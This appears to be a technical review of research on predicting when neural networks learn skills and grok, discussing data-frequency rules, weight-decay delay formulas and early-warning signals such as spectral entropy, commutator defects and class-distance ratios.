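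Zucchet and colleagues trace the plateau to attention. To recall a birthplace, the network has to retrieve information from the person's name, and the attention patterns that do this form during the plateau. When they trained a new network using the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared. The network uses the same patterns for every person, so examples about common people also help it learn about rare ones. A forecast based only on how often a rare person appears will miss this effect.

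### Equally frequent skills of unequal difficulty

The plateau can vary in length even when every training example calls for the same skill. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) describes a task in which the input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors with $d$ components each, and the answer depends only on the last vector. The network has to learn to attend to that vector and to compute the answer from it. At the start it spreads its attention evenly, so the last vector gets only $1/T$ of the weight and the computation improves slowly. Until the computation has improved, training does little to shift the attention. After that, progress on each speeds up the other, and the loss drops sharply.

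For a simplified attention layer, the plateau's length is roughly proportional to $T\sqrt{d}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Repeating the relevant vector $B$ times within a sequence shortens the plateau by a factor of about $B$. Every training example requires the skill, so the differences in plateau length come entirely from how hard the skill is to learn.

In a standard two-layer transformer trained with Adam, the plateau's length still followed a power law, but the exponents changed. Doubling the sequence length made the plateau about 1.7 times as long instead of 2, and doubling $d$ made it about 2.4 times as long instead of 1.4. Zucchet and colleagues found that the optimizer, the architecture and details of the task all affected the exponents, so a forecaster would have to measure them again for each new setting.

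They also tested a task that an induction head can solve, in which the network reads a list of paired tokens and then must give the partner of one of them. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau almost five times longer. Repeating the queried token within the list made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and using some tokens as queries more often than others made it appear up to twice as soon. Too much repetition led the networks to learn shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent partner, which fail when the queried token appears only once.

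### The domino effect

The $1/p_k$ rule also depends on the optimizer. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network with Adam on two parity tasks, one of which appeared a tenth as often as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long expected from the rule. The network began to make rapid progress on the rarer task just as it finished learning the common one, a pattern Liu and colleagues compare to falling dominoes.

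The explanation is clearest for sign gradient descent, a special case of Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. While the network is still learning the common task, that task's gradient is larger and determines the direction in which nearly every weight moves. Once the network has learned the common task, that gradient vanishes and the rare task's gradient determines the direction instead, with steps as large as before. Plain gradient descent adds the two gradients, so the network learns the rare task at its own slow rate from the start.

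Liu and colleagues capture this competition in an equation. If $u_i$ is the part of skill $i$ that the network has yet to learn, then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_iu_i}{\sum_j p_ju_j + N_0},$$

where $\eta$ is an effective learning rate and $N_0$ represents wasted effort. Suppose that $N_0$ is zero and one of two skills is far more common. At first the fraction is close to 1 for the common skill and close to 0 for the rare one, so the network learns the common skill in a time $1/\eta$. The fraction for the rare skill then rises to 1, and the network learns that skill in a further $1/\eta$. The rare skill takes twice as long in total, however rare it is.

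With a long list of skills and no wasted effort, the equation makes the learning time proportional to $k$. Skill 100 in the earlier example then takes 10 times as long to learn as skill 10, rather than 32 times. When Liu and colleagues trained real networks with Adam on the 500 parity subtasks, the loss fell at a rate between the two rules' predictions, at least for the settings that worked best. The true factor would then lie between 10 and 32. Both rules predict the same order, but under the equation each skill's learning time also depends on what else the network has to learn, so adding a more common skill to the data delays a rare one even if the rare skill's frequency stays the same.

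### Prerequisites

Some skills are easier to learn after others. A network that has to compute $x^8$, for example, may find it much easier once it can square numbers. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add this to the theory by making the learning time of a skill proportional to

$$\frac{\kappa}{p},$$

where $p$ is its frequency and $\kappa$ is its difficulty given what the network can already do. They trained a network on 64 parity tasks of equal complexity and found a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Even when difficulty is matched and no skill builds on another, then, some rarer skills come before more common ones.

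They next paired "parent" tasks with "child" tasks whose answers build on the parents'. When the child questions were 1.1 times as common as the parent questions, the network learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the children first, apparently by finding a way to answer them directly. So a network doesn't always need to learn a task's intended prerequisites first. Minniti and colleagues can't yet calculate $\kappa$ in advance either. They estimated it from the finished training run for a transformer that turns digits into English number names.

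Language models show a similar but imperfect pattern. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from four model families on 53 simple tasks, such as giving the "-ing" form of a verb, and 38 combinations of them, such as giving that form in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task passed the accuracy threshold no earlier than either component. It passed before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. The 54 cases include ties, which are likely because each model had only about 20 checkpoints.

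Liu and colleagues found that tasks passed 80% accuracy in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation was 0.87 for two models from the same project, even though one had trained on data with much more code. This difference in data presumably changed the frequencies of many skills, so the shared order may depend heavily on the difficulty of the tasks. The study did not separate the effects of frequency and difficulty. The agreement between models fell substantially when the threshold was set relative to each model's best score.

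The learning curve of a combined task could also be reconstructed from the curves of tasks that the model represents similarly, explaining 68% to 84% of the variation on average. But the method derives a task's internal representation from questions that the model answers correctly, so it can't forecast an ability before the model has it.

### From an order to a date

Frequency predicts the order in which skills are learned fairly well when they are about equally hard and don't build on one another. To predict when each skill will be learned, a forecaster also needs a calibration run on the same kind of network, with the same optimizer. Any error in the count then changes the predicted date proportionally, so under the $1/p_k$ rule, a skill half as common as the forecaster thought takes twice as long to learn as predicted. When difficulty varies or skills share circuits, frequency alone predicts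 neither the order nor the dates. In ordinary text it is also unclear what to count, because most predictions seem to draw on several skills.

For language models, the order in which earlier models learned skills may be a better guide than frequency, since using it doesn't require counting how often each skill appears in the data. Liu and colleagues suggest testing a new model on their tasks during training to see whether it is ahead of or behind schedule. But different models reach the threshold on the same task after different numbers of tokens, so a developer could use the order to predict which ability is likely to come next, but not when.

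## Can the grokking delay be computed from training settings?

In modular arithmetic, every training example requires the same skill, so how often the skill appears in the data can't explain why one run generalises at step 2,000 and another at step 40,000. The difference comes mostly from the training settings, mainly the weight decay, the learning rate and the share of all possible equations that the network trains on. Several papers from 2026 fit formulas that use these settings to predict when a network will generalise. For networks very similar to those used to calibrate it, the best formula is off by a little under 20% on average. Over a wider range of settings, predictions are typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

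### Weight decay as a clock

In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with about 220,000 weights to add two numbers modulo 97. They trained it on 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, it reached 99% accuracy on the training pairs after about 200 steps and on the test pairs after about 3,000, so the grokking delay was about 2,800 steps.

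Weight decay could set the length of this delay. A network needs larger weights to memorise thousands of separate answers than to fit them with a general rule for addition. Once the network has memorised the training pairs, the loss produces little change in the weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. The network then generalises at about the time its weight norm falls to a certain level.

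Let $V$ be the squared weight norm, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Each training step multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ and then adds a change based on the gradient. If that change were zero, each step would multiply $V$ by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$, which is about $1-2\eta\lambda$, so that

$$V_t = V_{\text{mem}}\,e^{-2\eta\lambda t},$$

where $V_{\text{mem}}$ is the value at memorisation and $t$ counts the steps since then. In practice the gradient still matters. The optimizer, AdamW, rescales the gradients, so even tiny ones produce sizeable steps, and these offset much of the shrinkage. Truong and colleagues represent this with a measured factor $\kappa$, which makes the rate $2\kappa\eta\lambda$. Setting $V_t$ equal to a threshold $V_\star$ and solving for $t$ gives

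$$\text{delay} = \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}.$$

In the example above, $V_{\text{mem}}$ is about 11,800, $V_\star$ is 2,501 and $\kappa$ is 0.252. The logarithm is 1.55 and $2\kappa\eta\lambda$ is 0.000504, so the formula gives about 3,080 steps, which is 10% too long. Without $\kappa$ it would give only 780. Halving the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the predicted delay, while doubling $V_{\text{mem}}$ adds a fixed 1,375 steps.

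Nobody can yet calculate $\kappa$ from the optimizer's settings. Its median was 0.24 over 39 runs of the one-layer transformer. It averaged 0.37 and 0.175 in two versions of a two-layer transformer that differed in details such as normalisation. A forecaster who took the value from the wrong version would be off by about a factor of two.

### Tests on other settings

To test the formula, Truong and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ and $V_\star$ from ten runs at the settings in the example. They then predicted the delay in 26 runs of the one-layer transformer at other learning rates and weight decays. The delays covered a 41-fold range, and the mean error was 17.7%. Since the delay varies by about 20% between runs at the same settings, there isn't much room for improvement.

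Most of this accuracy comes from the product $\eta\lambda$. A rough estimate that ignores the norm and scales the example's 3,000 steps in inverse proportion to $\eta\lambda$ misses the median generalisation times at the nine held-out settings by about 22% on average. Measuring the norm in each run therefore seems to improve the prediction only a little.

The norm should matter more when the modulus changes, because $\eta\lambda$ then stays the same. The mean error was 23.3% over 46 runs that included other moduli and a network without attention. The error was 9.5% at modulus 89 but 69.5% at modulus 53. At modulus 53, $V_{\text{mem}}$ is about 7,300, so the formula gives a delay of about 2,100 steps, but the median run generalised at step 8,100. Truong and colleagues point out that the threshold is lower at this modulus, about 1,200. Using that value raises the forecast only to about 3,600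 steps, so something else must also differ. The wider test is also weaker evidence about new architectures than it looks, because four of the ten calibration runs already used the network without attention.

The formula's accuracy also depends on which test accuracy threshold defines the event. In one of the two-layer transformers, 29 runs reached 95% test accuracy between steps 2,040 and 4,240. Nine of them reached 99% much later, one not until step 46,880, because the norm fell too far and had to grow back. After recalibration on the other 20 runs, the formula predicted when these nine would reach 95% with a mean error of 15.5%, but it can't predict when they would reach 99%.

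### Sweeps of weight decay and learning rate

A group including some of the same researchers had published an earlier version of the formula in March, in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026). This version uses the norm after grokking, $V_{\text{post}}$, in place of the threshold. The paper derives the delay's dependence on $\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})/(\eta\lambda)$ for ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, assuming that the network behaves almost linearly once it has memorised the data. To test the formula with AdamW, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer on half of the pairs modulo 97, with ten runs at each weight decay. The last column below is worked back from the adjusted delays the paper reports.

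| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean step of generalisation | $\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})$ | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 1.94 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 2.37 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2.40 | 2,100 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2.28 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | about 0 | – |
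| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

At a weight decay of 2 or more, the network can't form a memorised solution with a high norm, so there is no gap for the norm to close. The failures at 0.01 and below are less informative. Truong and colleagues report no generalisation there within 15,000 steps, but the inverse law predicts that a network with a weight decay of 0.01 would generalise only after step 100,000.

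Raising weight decay tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, made the network generalise only six times sooner. Slower memorisation explains the shortfall better than the lower norm at memorisation, which Truong and colleagues blame. The time to memorise the training pairs roughly doubled, from about 600 steps to 1,100, while the delay between memorising and generalising shrank about twelvefold. The lower norm can't be the cause, because the norm after grokking fell even further, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two norms rose slightly. The inverse law therefore describes the delay fairly well, but not the total time to generalise.

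The inverse law fit the learning rate less closely. Lowering the rate from 0.002 to 0.0001, a factor of 20, raised the mean time from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of 120. In the first-passage experiments, the same change raised the median time from 1,700 steps to 35,600, a factor of about 21. The results at a weight decay of 2 disagree even more. With the same learning rate and modulus, the median generalisation time in the first-passage experiments was 1,400 steps, whereas most of the March runs never generalised. The March networks trained on half of the pairs in batches of 512, while the first-passage networks trained on 40% of the pairs, using all of them at every step. Neither paper tests whether these differences explain the disagreement.

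### Holding the norm in place

If the shrinking weight norm sets the delay, then stopping the shrinkage should prevent generalisation. Truong and colleagues tested this in two ways, starting when the network had memorised its training data. In three runs they rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm constant, and in three others they removed weight decay. None of these six runs generalised within 30,000 steps, while all three unmodified runs did so within about 4,000.

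Shrinking the norm by hand did not speed up generalisation, however. According to the formula, cutting every weight by 10% at memorisation should shorten the delay by about 420 steps, but the median change was an 80-step increase. This is weak evidence because there were only three runs, but it fits the finding that the weights changed direction more in networks that generalised. The untouched networks generalised after their weights had turned about 47 degrees from their direction at memorisation, while the weights in the six failed runs turned only about 12 degrees. Rescaling all the weights together doesn't change their direction. Truong and colleagues conclude that generalisation requires both a fall in the norm and a change in direction.

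A later experiment cast doubt on the idea of a threshold. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network without attention on addition modulo 59. Without intervention, the network generalised when its weight norm (not squared) had fallen to about 54.6. They then held the norm fixed at various multiples of this value by rescaling the weights after every step.

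| Clamped norm, relative to 54.6 | Median step of generalisation |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network generalised at each of these norms, so the norm doesn't have to cross a particular threshold. Between norms of 0.85 and 1.25, the time to generalise grew exponentially with the clamped norm, roughly doubling for every extra 0.1. Raising the learning rate eightfold mattered much less, typically cutting the time roughly in half. Rescaling the weights only once had almost no effect, because the norm soon drifted back.

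At 1.30, no run generalised before step 20,000, although most did by step 30,000. Anyone who had stopped the experiment at step 20,000 would have concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. The runs with a frozen norm may also have failed because they ended too early, since their norm was about 2.2 times the level at which untouched runs generalised. The clamping results can't settle this, because those runs used a transformer with LayerNorm, an operation that rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size.

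LayerNorm makes the overall size of many weights irrelevant to the output, which weakens the link between weight norm and the timing of generalisation. When Truong and colleagues added it to a one-layer attention model, the total norm at generalisation was no longer consistent. Clamping any one group of weights at a high norm delayed generalisation by at most a factor of two. Without LayerNorm, the same model had an exponential delay about twice as steep as the network without attention. Nearly all modern language models contain normalisation layers, so their total weight norm is unlikely to be a good predictor of when they will generalise.

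The exponential delay also did not fully carry over to a sparse parity task, where clamping the weight norm at a high value slowed the network no more than weak weight decay does.

Weight decay isn't necessary for grokking. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives an infinite delay, but the network that Power and colleagues trained without weight decay eventually generalised. Truong and colleagues also cite experiments on handwritten digits and film reviews in which networks grokked while their norm was rising. The formula therefore describes only one way that a network can come to generalise, and a forecaster has to know that it applies to the network in question.

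### A fit over 384 configurations

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, took a more empirical approach. The experiment covered 384 combinations of task, network width, data fraction, learning rate and weight decay, with one run of up to 150,000 steps for each. The tasks were addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, and the networks had two hidden layers and no attention. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalised, and their times followed

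$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\,D^{-2.04}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,\lambda^{-0.64},$$

where $T$ is the step at which test accuracy passes 95%, $H$ is the width and $D$ is the fraction of possible equations used for training. Doubling the data fraction makes the network generalise about 4.1 times sooner. Doubling the weight decay makes it 1.6 times sooner and doubling the learning rate 1.4 times, where the inverse law would have a factor of two for each.

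One reason for the difference is that $T$ includes the time needed to memorise the training data. In Kataria's experiment, $\eta\lambda$ ranged from 0.0001 to 0.09. With the constants from the worked example, the delay would range from about 31,000 steps down to 34. A network can't generalise in 34 steps if memorising takes hundreds, so the total time falls more slowly than the delay. This also happened in the March experiments, where the delay fell roughly as $\lambda^{-1.1}$ between weight decays of 0.1 and 1, but the total time fell only as $\lambda^{-0.8}$.

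Excluding the runs that failed to generalise in time probably also flattens the curve. Fewer than 60% of configurations with a weight decay of 0.1 generalised within 150,000 steps, compared with nearly all of those at 1 or above, so at weak decay the fit includes only the quicker runs. A single exponent also averages over very different conditions. Kataria found that weight decay matters less when data are plentiful, and a quarter of the configurations used 97% of all possible equations. The paper doesn't measure how much each of these effects contributes.

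The data fraction has the largest exponent, but it doesn't appear in the norm formula. It could affect the delay through $V_{\text{mem}}$, $V_\star$ or $\kappa$. It probably doesn't act through the threshold $V_\star$, because in the clamping paper's unclamped runs the norm at generalisation varied by only 1–2% as the data fraction went from 30% to 65%. If it acted only through $V_{\text{mem}}$, a fourfold cut in the delay would require $V_{\text{mem}}$ to fall from 4.7 times the threshold to about 1.5 times. All the first-passage runs on modular arithmetic used 40% of the pairs, so they can't show whether this happens.

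The power law explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of $T$. Adding interactions between the settings and a term for the task raises this to 82%. Kataria tested the larger model by leaving out all the runs at one value of a setting and predicting them from the rest. Depending on which setting was left out, the median error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and the 90th-percentile error was a factor of 2.5 to 3.4. If the forecast is step 10,000, the network has about an even chance of generalising between steps 6,700 and 15,000. Random seeds explain little of this error, since repeated runs of one configuration typically varied by about 8%.

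### What has to be measured first

None of these formulas can predict when grokking will happen from the training settings alone. Kataria's comes closest because it uses no measurements from the new run, but its constants come from about 300 earlier runs on the same tasks. The first-passage formula needs only ten calibration runs, but the forecaster also has to wait until the new network memorises its training data and then measure $V_{\text{mem}}$. Memorisation happens early, so in the worked example the forecast still has a lead time of about 2,800 steps in a run of 3,000.

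It may be possible to skip measuring $V_{\text{mem}}$. Truong and colleagues found that $V_\star$ was usually close to 0.195 times $V_{\text{mem}}$ in the one-layer transformer. The ratio was similar in Kataria's networks, where the norm at generalisation was typically 0.42 times the norm at memorisation, which gives 0.18 when squared. If the ratio were constant, the delay would be $1.63/(2\kappa\eta\lambda)$, which can be calculated before training. But this formula gives about 3,240 steps for every modulus at the standard settings, while the median generalisation times ranged from 2,600 steps at modulus 113 to 8,100 at modulus 53.

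The March paper proposes a forecast that needs no earlier runs. It fits a curve to the norm over the first 100 steps or so after memorisation and extrapolates to the level where the norm should settle. Over 60 runs that differed only in seed, Truong and colleagues found a mean error of 34.6%, and 57 of the forecasts were too late. The delays varied by only about 19%, so guessing the average delay from earlier runs every time would have given an error of roughly 15%. Correcting the bias towards late forecasts would improve accuracy, but it would require calibrating on earlier runs, which the method is meant to avoid.

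The false-alarm rate is unknown, because the published error figures come from runs that generalised. To predict whether grokking will happen, Truong and colleagues suggest checking that $V_{\text{mem}}$ is more than twice the level where the norm will settle. At a weight decay of 2 the two were about equal, and seven of the ten runs failed to generalise, but the other three succeeded after about 44,000 steps. On sparse parity the norm rose after memorisation, so the check would again be negative. All 15 of those networks generalised anyway, at about the same time as they fitted the training data or earlier. A negative result can therefore mean that the ability will arrive without a delay.

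A forecast made before memorisation would need a different signal, such as early oscillations in the loss or its curvature.

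## Which measurements change before a network groks?

During the grokking delay, while test accuracy is uninformative, other quantities change, some of them thousands of steps before test accuracy rises. Most are poor predictors of when it will rise, and several also change in networks that never grok.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that grokking typically occurs only on small algorithmic datasets, and that attempts to find it in realistic settings had so far failed. These signals are therefore more useful for testing whether a hidden transition has measurable precursors than for monitoring large models.

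### Oscillations in the training loss

The earliest signal comes from the first few hundred steps. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, noticed that the loss oscillates in networks that later generalise. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and analysed the training loss over the first 400 steps. After filtering out the slow trend, they used a Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves of different frequencies, and added up the energy of the waves:

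$$E = \int |\mathcal{F}(L)(\omega)|^2\, d\omega.$$

Here $L$ is the filtered loss and $\mathcal{F}(L)(\omega)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $\omega$. For a curve centred on zero, this energy is essentially the variance, so it is high when the loss swung widely.

Notsawo and colleagues then drew two maps over learning rate and weight decay, one of the energy and one of validation accuracy at step 10,000. The maps looked similar. In one example, the network memorised its training data before step 300 and generalised at about step 7,000, so a correct forecast at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps ahead.

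This method predicts whether a network will generalise, but not when. The evidence is also weak, because a resemblance between two maps doesn't give an alarm threshold or a false-alarm rate. Notsawo and colleagues count any generalisation as grokking, even without a long delay. Learning rate and weight decay probably affect both the oscillations and the outcome, so the energy is only useful if it predicts the outcome better than those settings alone, and the maps can't show whether it does.

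### Fourier components and spectral entropy

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a more specific signal by working out what a grokked network computes. Their one-layer transformer, trained on addition modulo $p$, represents each number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$ for a few frequencies $w$, each a multiple of $2\pi/p$. It then combines the two numbers using identities such as

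$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Adding $p$ to the sum takes the wave through a whole number of cycles, so the result depends only on the sum modulo $p$.

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the finished network to find which Fourier frequencies it used. They then went back to earlier checkpoints and measured how well the network did using only these frequencies, and how much worse it did without them. The Fourier components grew steadily while test accuracy stayed low. Accuracy jumped only later, as the network got rid of what it had memorised. Progress can therefore be gradual while test accuracy is still low, but someone watching a new task for the first time could not have measured it this way, because they would have no finished network to reverse-engineer.

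Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, take the ten directions in which the network's final internal signals vary most and find the Fourier wave that best matches each, so they don't have to choose the frequencies in advance. In five runs on addition modulo 97, the average match rose from 0.115 at the start to about 0.25 by step 200, and to 0.62 at grokking. The measurement still assumes the solution consists of waves. The level of the match also doesn't show when a network will grok, since the networks grokked at values from 0.54 to 0.75, between steps 9,200 and 26,500.

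Truong and colleagues' main signal, *spectral entropy*, requires no knowledge of the algorithm. If the internal signals have $d$ dimensions and a fraction $p_k$ of their variance lies along the $k$-th principal direction, then

$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln d}.$$

The entropy $\tilde H$ equals 1 when the variance is spread evenly across directions and 0 when it all lies in one direction. In ten runs, it fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 at grokking. A formula fitted to these runs estimates the number of steps remaining before grokking as roughly $245{,}000\,(\tilde H-0.609)^{1.65}$. At an entropy of 0.70, that is about 4,700 steps.

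The formula helps predict when a network will grok, but less than its headline error of 4.1% suggests. That figure applies to forecasts made just before grokking. Across the whole delay, the errors had a standard deviation of about 3,000 steps (a 95% range of ±6,000). The paper's confidence interval implies that the grokking times themselves had a standard deviation of about 4,000 steps, so the formula does only somewhat better than guessing the average. It was still a better predictor than the weight norm, which rose and levelled off in these runs instead of shrinking.

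Truong and colleagues set the threshold at 0.609, the average entropy at the moment of grokking, which a forecaster can't know until some runs have grokked. They report that entropy fell below this threshold before grokking in all ten runs. But in one run it was still 0.654 at grokking, and since it fell steadily, that run can't have crossed the threshold beforehand. The reported lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, based on a drop in entropy of more than 0.05 over five measurements.

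Entropy also gave a false alarm in a network without attention. It fell from 0.76 to 0.15, yet test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The match with Fourier waves, a measure that requires knowing the algorithm, never exceeded about 0.05 in that network, so it would not have given a false alarm.

### Taking two gradient steps in either order

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, looks for changes in the curvature of the loss. Take two batches of training examples, $A$ and $B$. Starting from the current weights, take one gradient step on $A$ and then one on $B$, and call the result $\theta_{AB}$. Then return to the same starting weights and take the steps in the opposite order to get $\theta_{BA}$. If the gradients were the same everywhere nearby, the order would make no difference. On a curved surface, a step on one batch changes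 the gradient for the other. The *commutator defect* measures the resulting gap:

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\|\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\|}{\|\eta g_A\|\,\|\eta g_B\|},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients at the starting weights.

For small steps, the difference in the numerator is about $\eta^2(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B)$, where $H_A$ and $H_B$ contain the second derivatives of the loss on each batch. The step size cancels, but the denominator has one more factor of the gradient than the numerator. The defect can therefore rise just because the gradients have shrunk, as they tend to do once a network has memorised its data.

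Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times the median of its first three values. In transformers with about 290,000 weights, trained on four operations modulo 97, it went off 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. This happened in all 12 runs at the standard learning rate.

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) applied the same rule to two other tasks, so the threshold was not tuned to them. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of brackets and outputs the nesting depth at each position. The alarm preceded grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in all 15 Dyck runs that did. At the slowest learning rates, it went off with 95–97% of the time to grokking remaining.

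These are long lead times, but the alarm contains little information about the date. The runs in each row of this table differ only in random seed:

| Task and learning rate | Alarm → grokking | Alarm → grokking | Alarm → grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 → 2,900 | 200 → 4,400 | 200 → 7,500 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 1,000 → 44,000 | 9,000 → 32,000 | 13,500 → 29,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 → 1,800 | 1,500 → 4,000 | 1,500 → 16,000 |

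In the second row, the earliest alarm belongs to the slowest run.

Xu also fits power laws in which lead time grows as the grokking time raised to the power 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. The exponents exceed 1, so the alarm comes proportionally earlier in slower runs. The close fits are weak evidence that the alarm responds to anything in the network. Lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm time, so when the alarm comes early, the fit mostly compares the grokking time with itself. On the same 11 SCAN runs, an alarm fixed at step 1,000 would give an exponent of about 1.21, and the fit would explain 98.5% of the variation in the logarithm of lead time, compared with 99.0% for the real alarm.

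The fitted law is no better for calculating when a network will grok. For a SCAN alarm at step 1,500, it has two solutions, which put grokking at about step 4,800 or step 29,000.

The lead times also depend heavily on the definition of grokking. In the Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm came 2,700 to 7,300 steps before grokking when Xu required 98% accuracy at three consecutive measurements. Elsewhere in the same paper, Xu defines grokking as first reaching 95% accuracy, and the alarm came only 400 to 1,200 steps before it for the same seeds.

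A more serious problem is that the defect also rises in runs that never grok. Xu trained networks on two harder operations, $a^2+ab+b^2$ and $a^3+ab$, and none learned to generalise. The defect still rose to 30–50 times its early value, well past the tenfold threshold. In runs that grokked it eventually rose more than 500-fold, so a higher threshold could separate the groups. But Xu notes that their curves overlap early on, and a higher threshold would shorten the lead time. For SCAN and Dyck, Xu reports no false positives among six runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the six grokked, and doesn't show whether the alarm went off.

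Experiments that changed the curvature directly had different effects on different tasks. Pushing the weights in the direction of the commutator made no difference in modular arithmetic, where all 27 runs grokked at about the usual time. On Dyck, a single push cut the grokking time from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, while on SCAN it prevented grokking within the training budget. Xu also suppressed the parts of the gradient outside the few directions in which the weights mostly moved, which delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. Curvature may therefore be involved in grokking, but a given rise in the defect can be followed by different outcomes.

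### Singular values of the weights

Xu also tracked the singular values of the attention weights, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main input directions. In modular arithmetic, the two largest values in one matrix became nearly equal before one became dominant. In a typical addition run, they were closest at step 1,700, one was dominant by step 2,800, and the network grokked at step 3,100. In SCAN and Dyck, however, one value became dominant only after grokking, so this change does not always precede grokking.

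A measure based on recent weight changes has a better record on control runs. Xu put the ten most recent changes in the attention weights into a matrix and calculated the gap between the squares of its second and third singular values. In all 12 modular arithmetic runs with weight decay, the gap shrank before grokking, by a factor of 40 on average. Only one of 12 matching runs without weight decay showed any decline, and that network also grokked, at step 41,700. Xu estimates that the decline precedes grokking by about 1,000 steps. But Xu measured the declines from an early peak to the grokking step, which nobody can identify in advance, so these results don't test whether the measure could warn of grokking during a run.

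### Distances between classes

The *inter/intra-class distance ratio*, or ILDR, measures whether the network has begun to sort examples it hasn't trained on. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, groups held-out examples by their correct answer and takes the network's internal signals just before the output layer. The ratio is

$$\text{ILDR} = \frac{\text{mean squared distance between group centres}}{\text{mean squared distance of examples from their own centre}}.$$

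The ratio rises as examples with the same answer draw together and groups with different answers move apart. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold using one seed and then kept it fixed.

In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy passed 95%, and 950 steps before on average. Unlike the commutator alarm, it also helped predict when the network would grok. Predicting grokking 950 steps after each alarm gives an average error of about 210 steps, compared with 350 for always guessing the mean grokking time of 5,100 steps. Both methods use averages from the same eight runs they are tested on, so errors on new runs would probably be somewhat larger.

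Older signals did worse. The weight norm crossed its threshold about 450 steps after grokking on average. Golwala also tried a running average of the gradient, taken from the Grokfast method, which gave alarms from 2,300 steps early to 6,500 steps late. The comparison doesn't include the loss on the same held-out examples, which takes less compute and might also improve before accuracy does.

ILDR's lead time varies greatly with the task and the amount of data. It was 2,900 steps for division and 14,800 for combining permutations of five objects. When the network trained on 40% of the possible equations, the alarm came 500 steps after the network grokked, partly because the rule can't give an alarm before step 3,000, which is when grokking happened. Most of these other settings have only one run each, but a forecaster who added 950 steps to the permutation alarm would have predicted grokking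 almost 14,000 steps too early.

In five of Golwala's runs with fixed settings, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%. Every unaltered run grokked, so the experiments give no false-alarm rate. But the alarm doesn't make generalisation inevitable. In a separate test, Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth when the alarm went off, and two of three networks then failed to grok within 20,000 steps.

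### Alarms on fresh runs

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report lead time and false alarms together. They record the probability that a network assigns to the correct answer for each of 100 training examples. Within each 500-step window, they fit a linear rule that predicts how the distribution of these probabilities will change. They use the rule's error as their signal because it should grow when the network starts to change in a new way.

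The signal was tested on 17 modular addition runs with new random seeds, and five of the runs grokked. The main rule requires the error to exceed ten times its baseline in two consecutive windows.

| Alarm threshold | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times, two windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | – |

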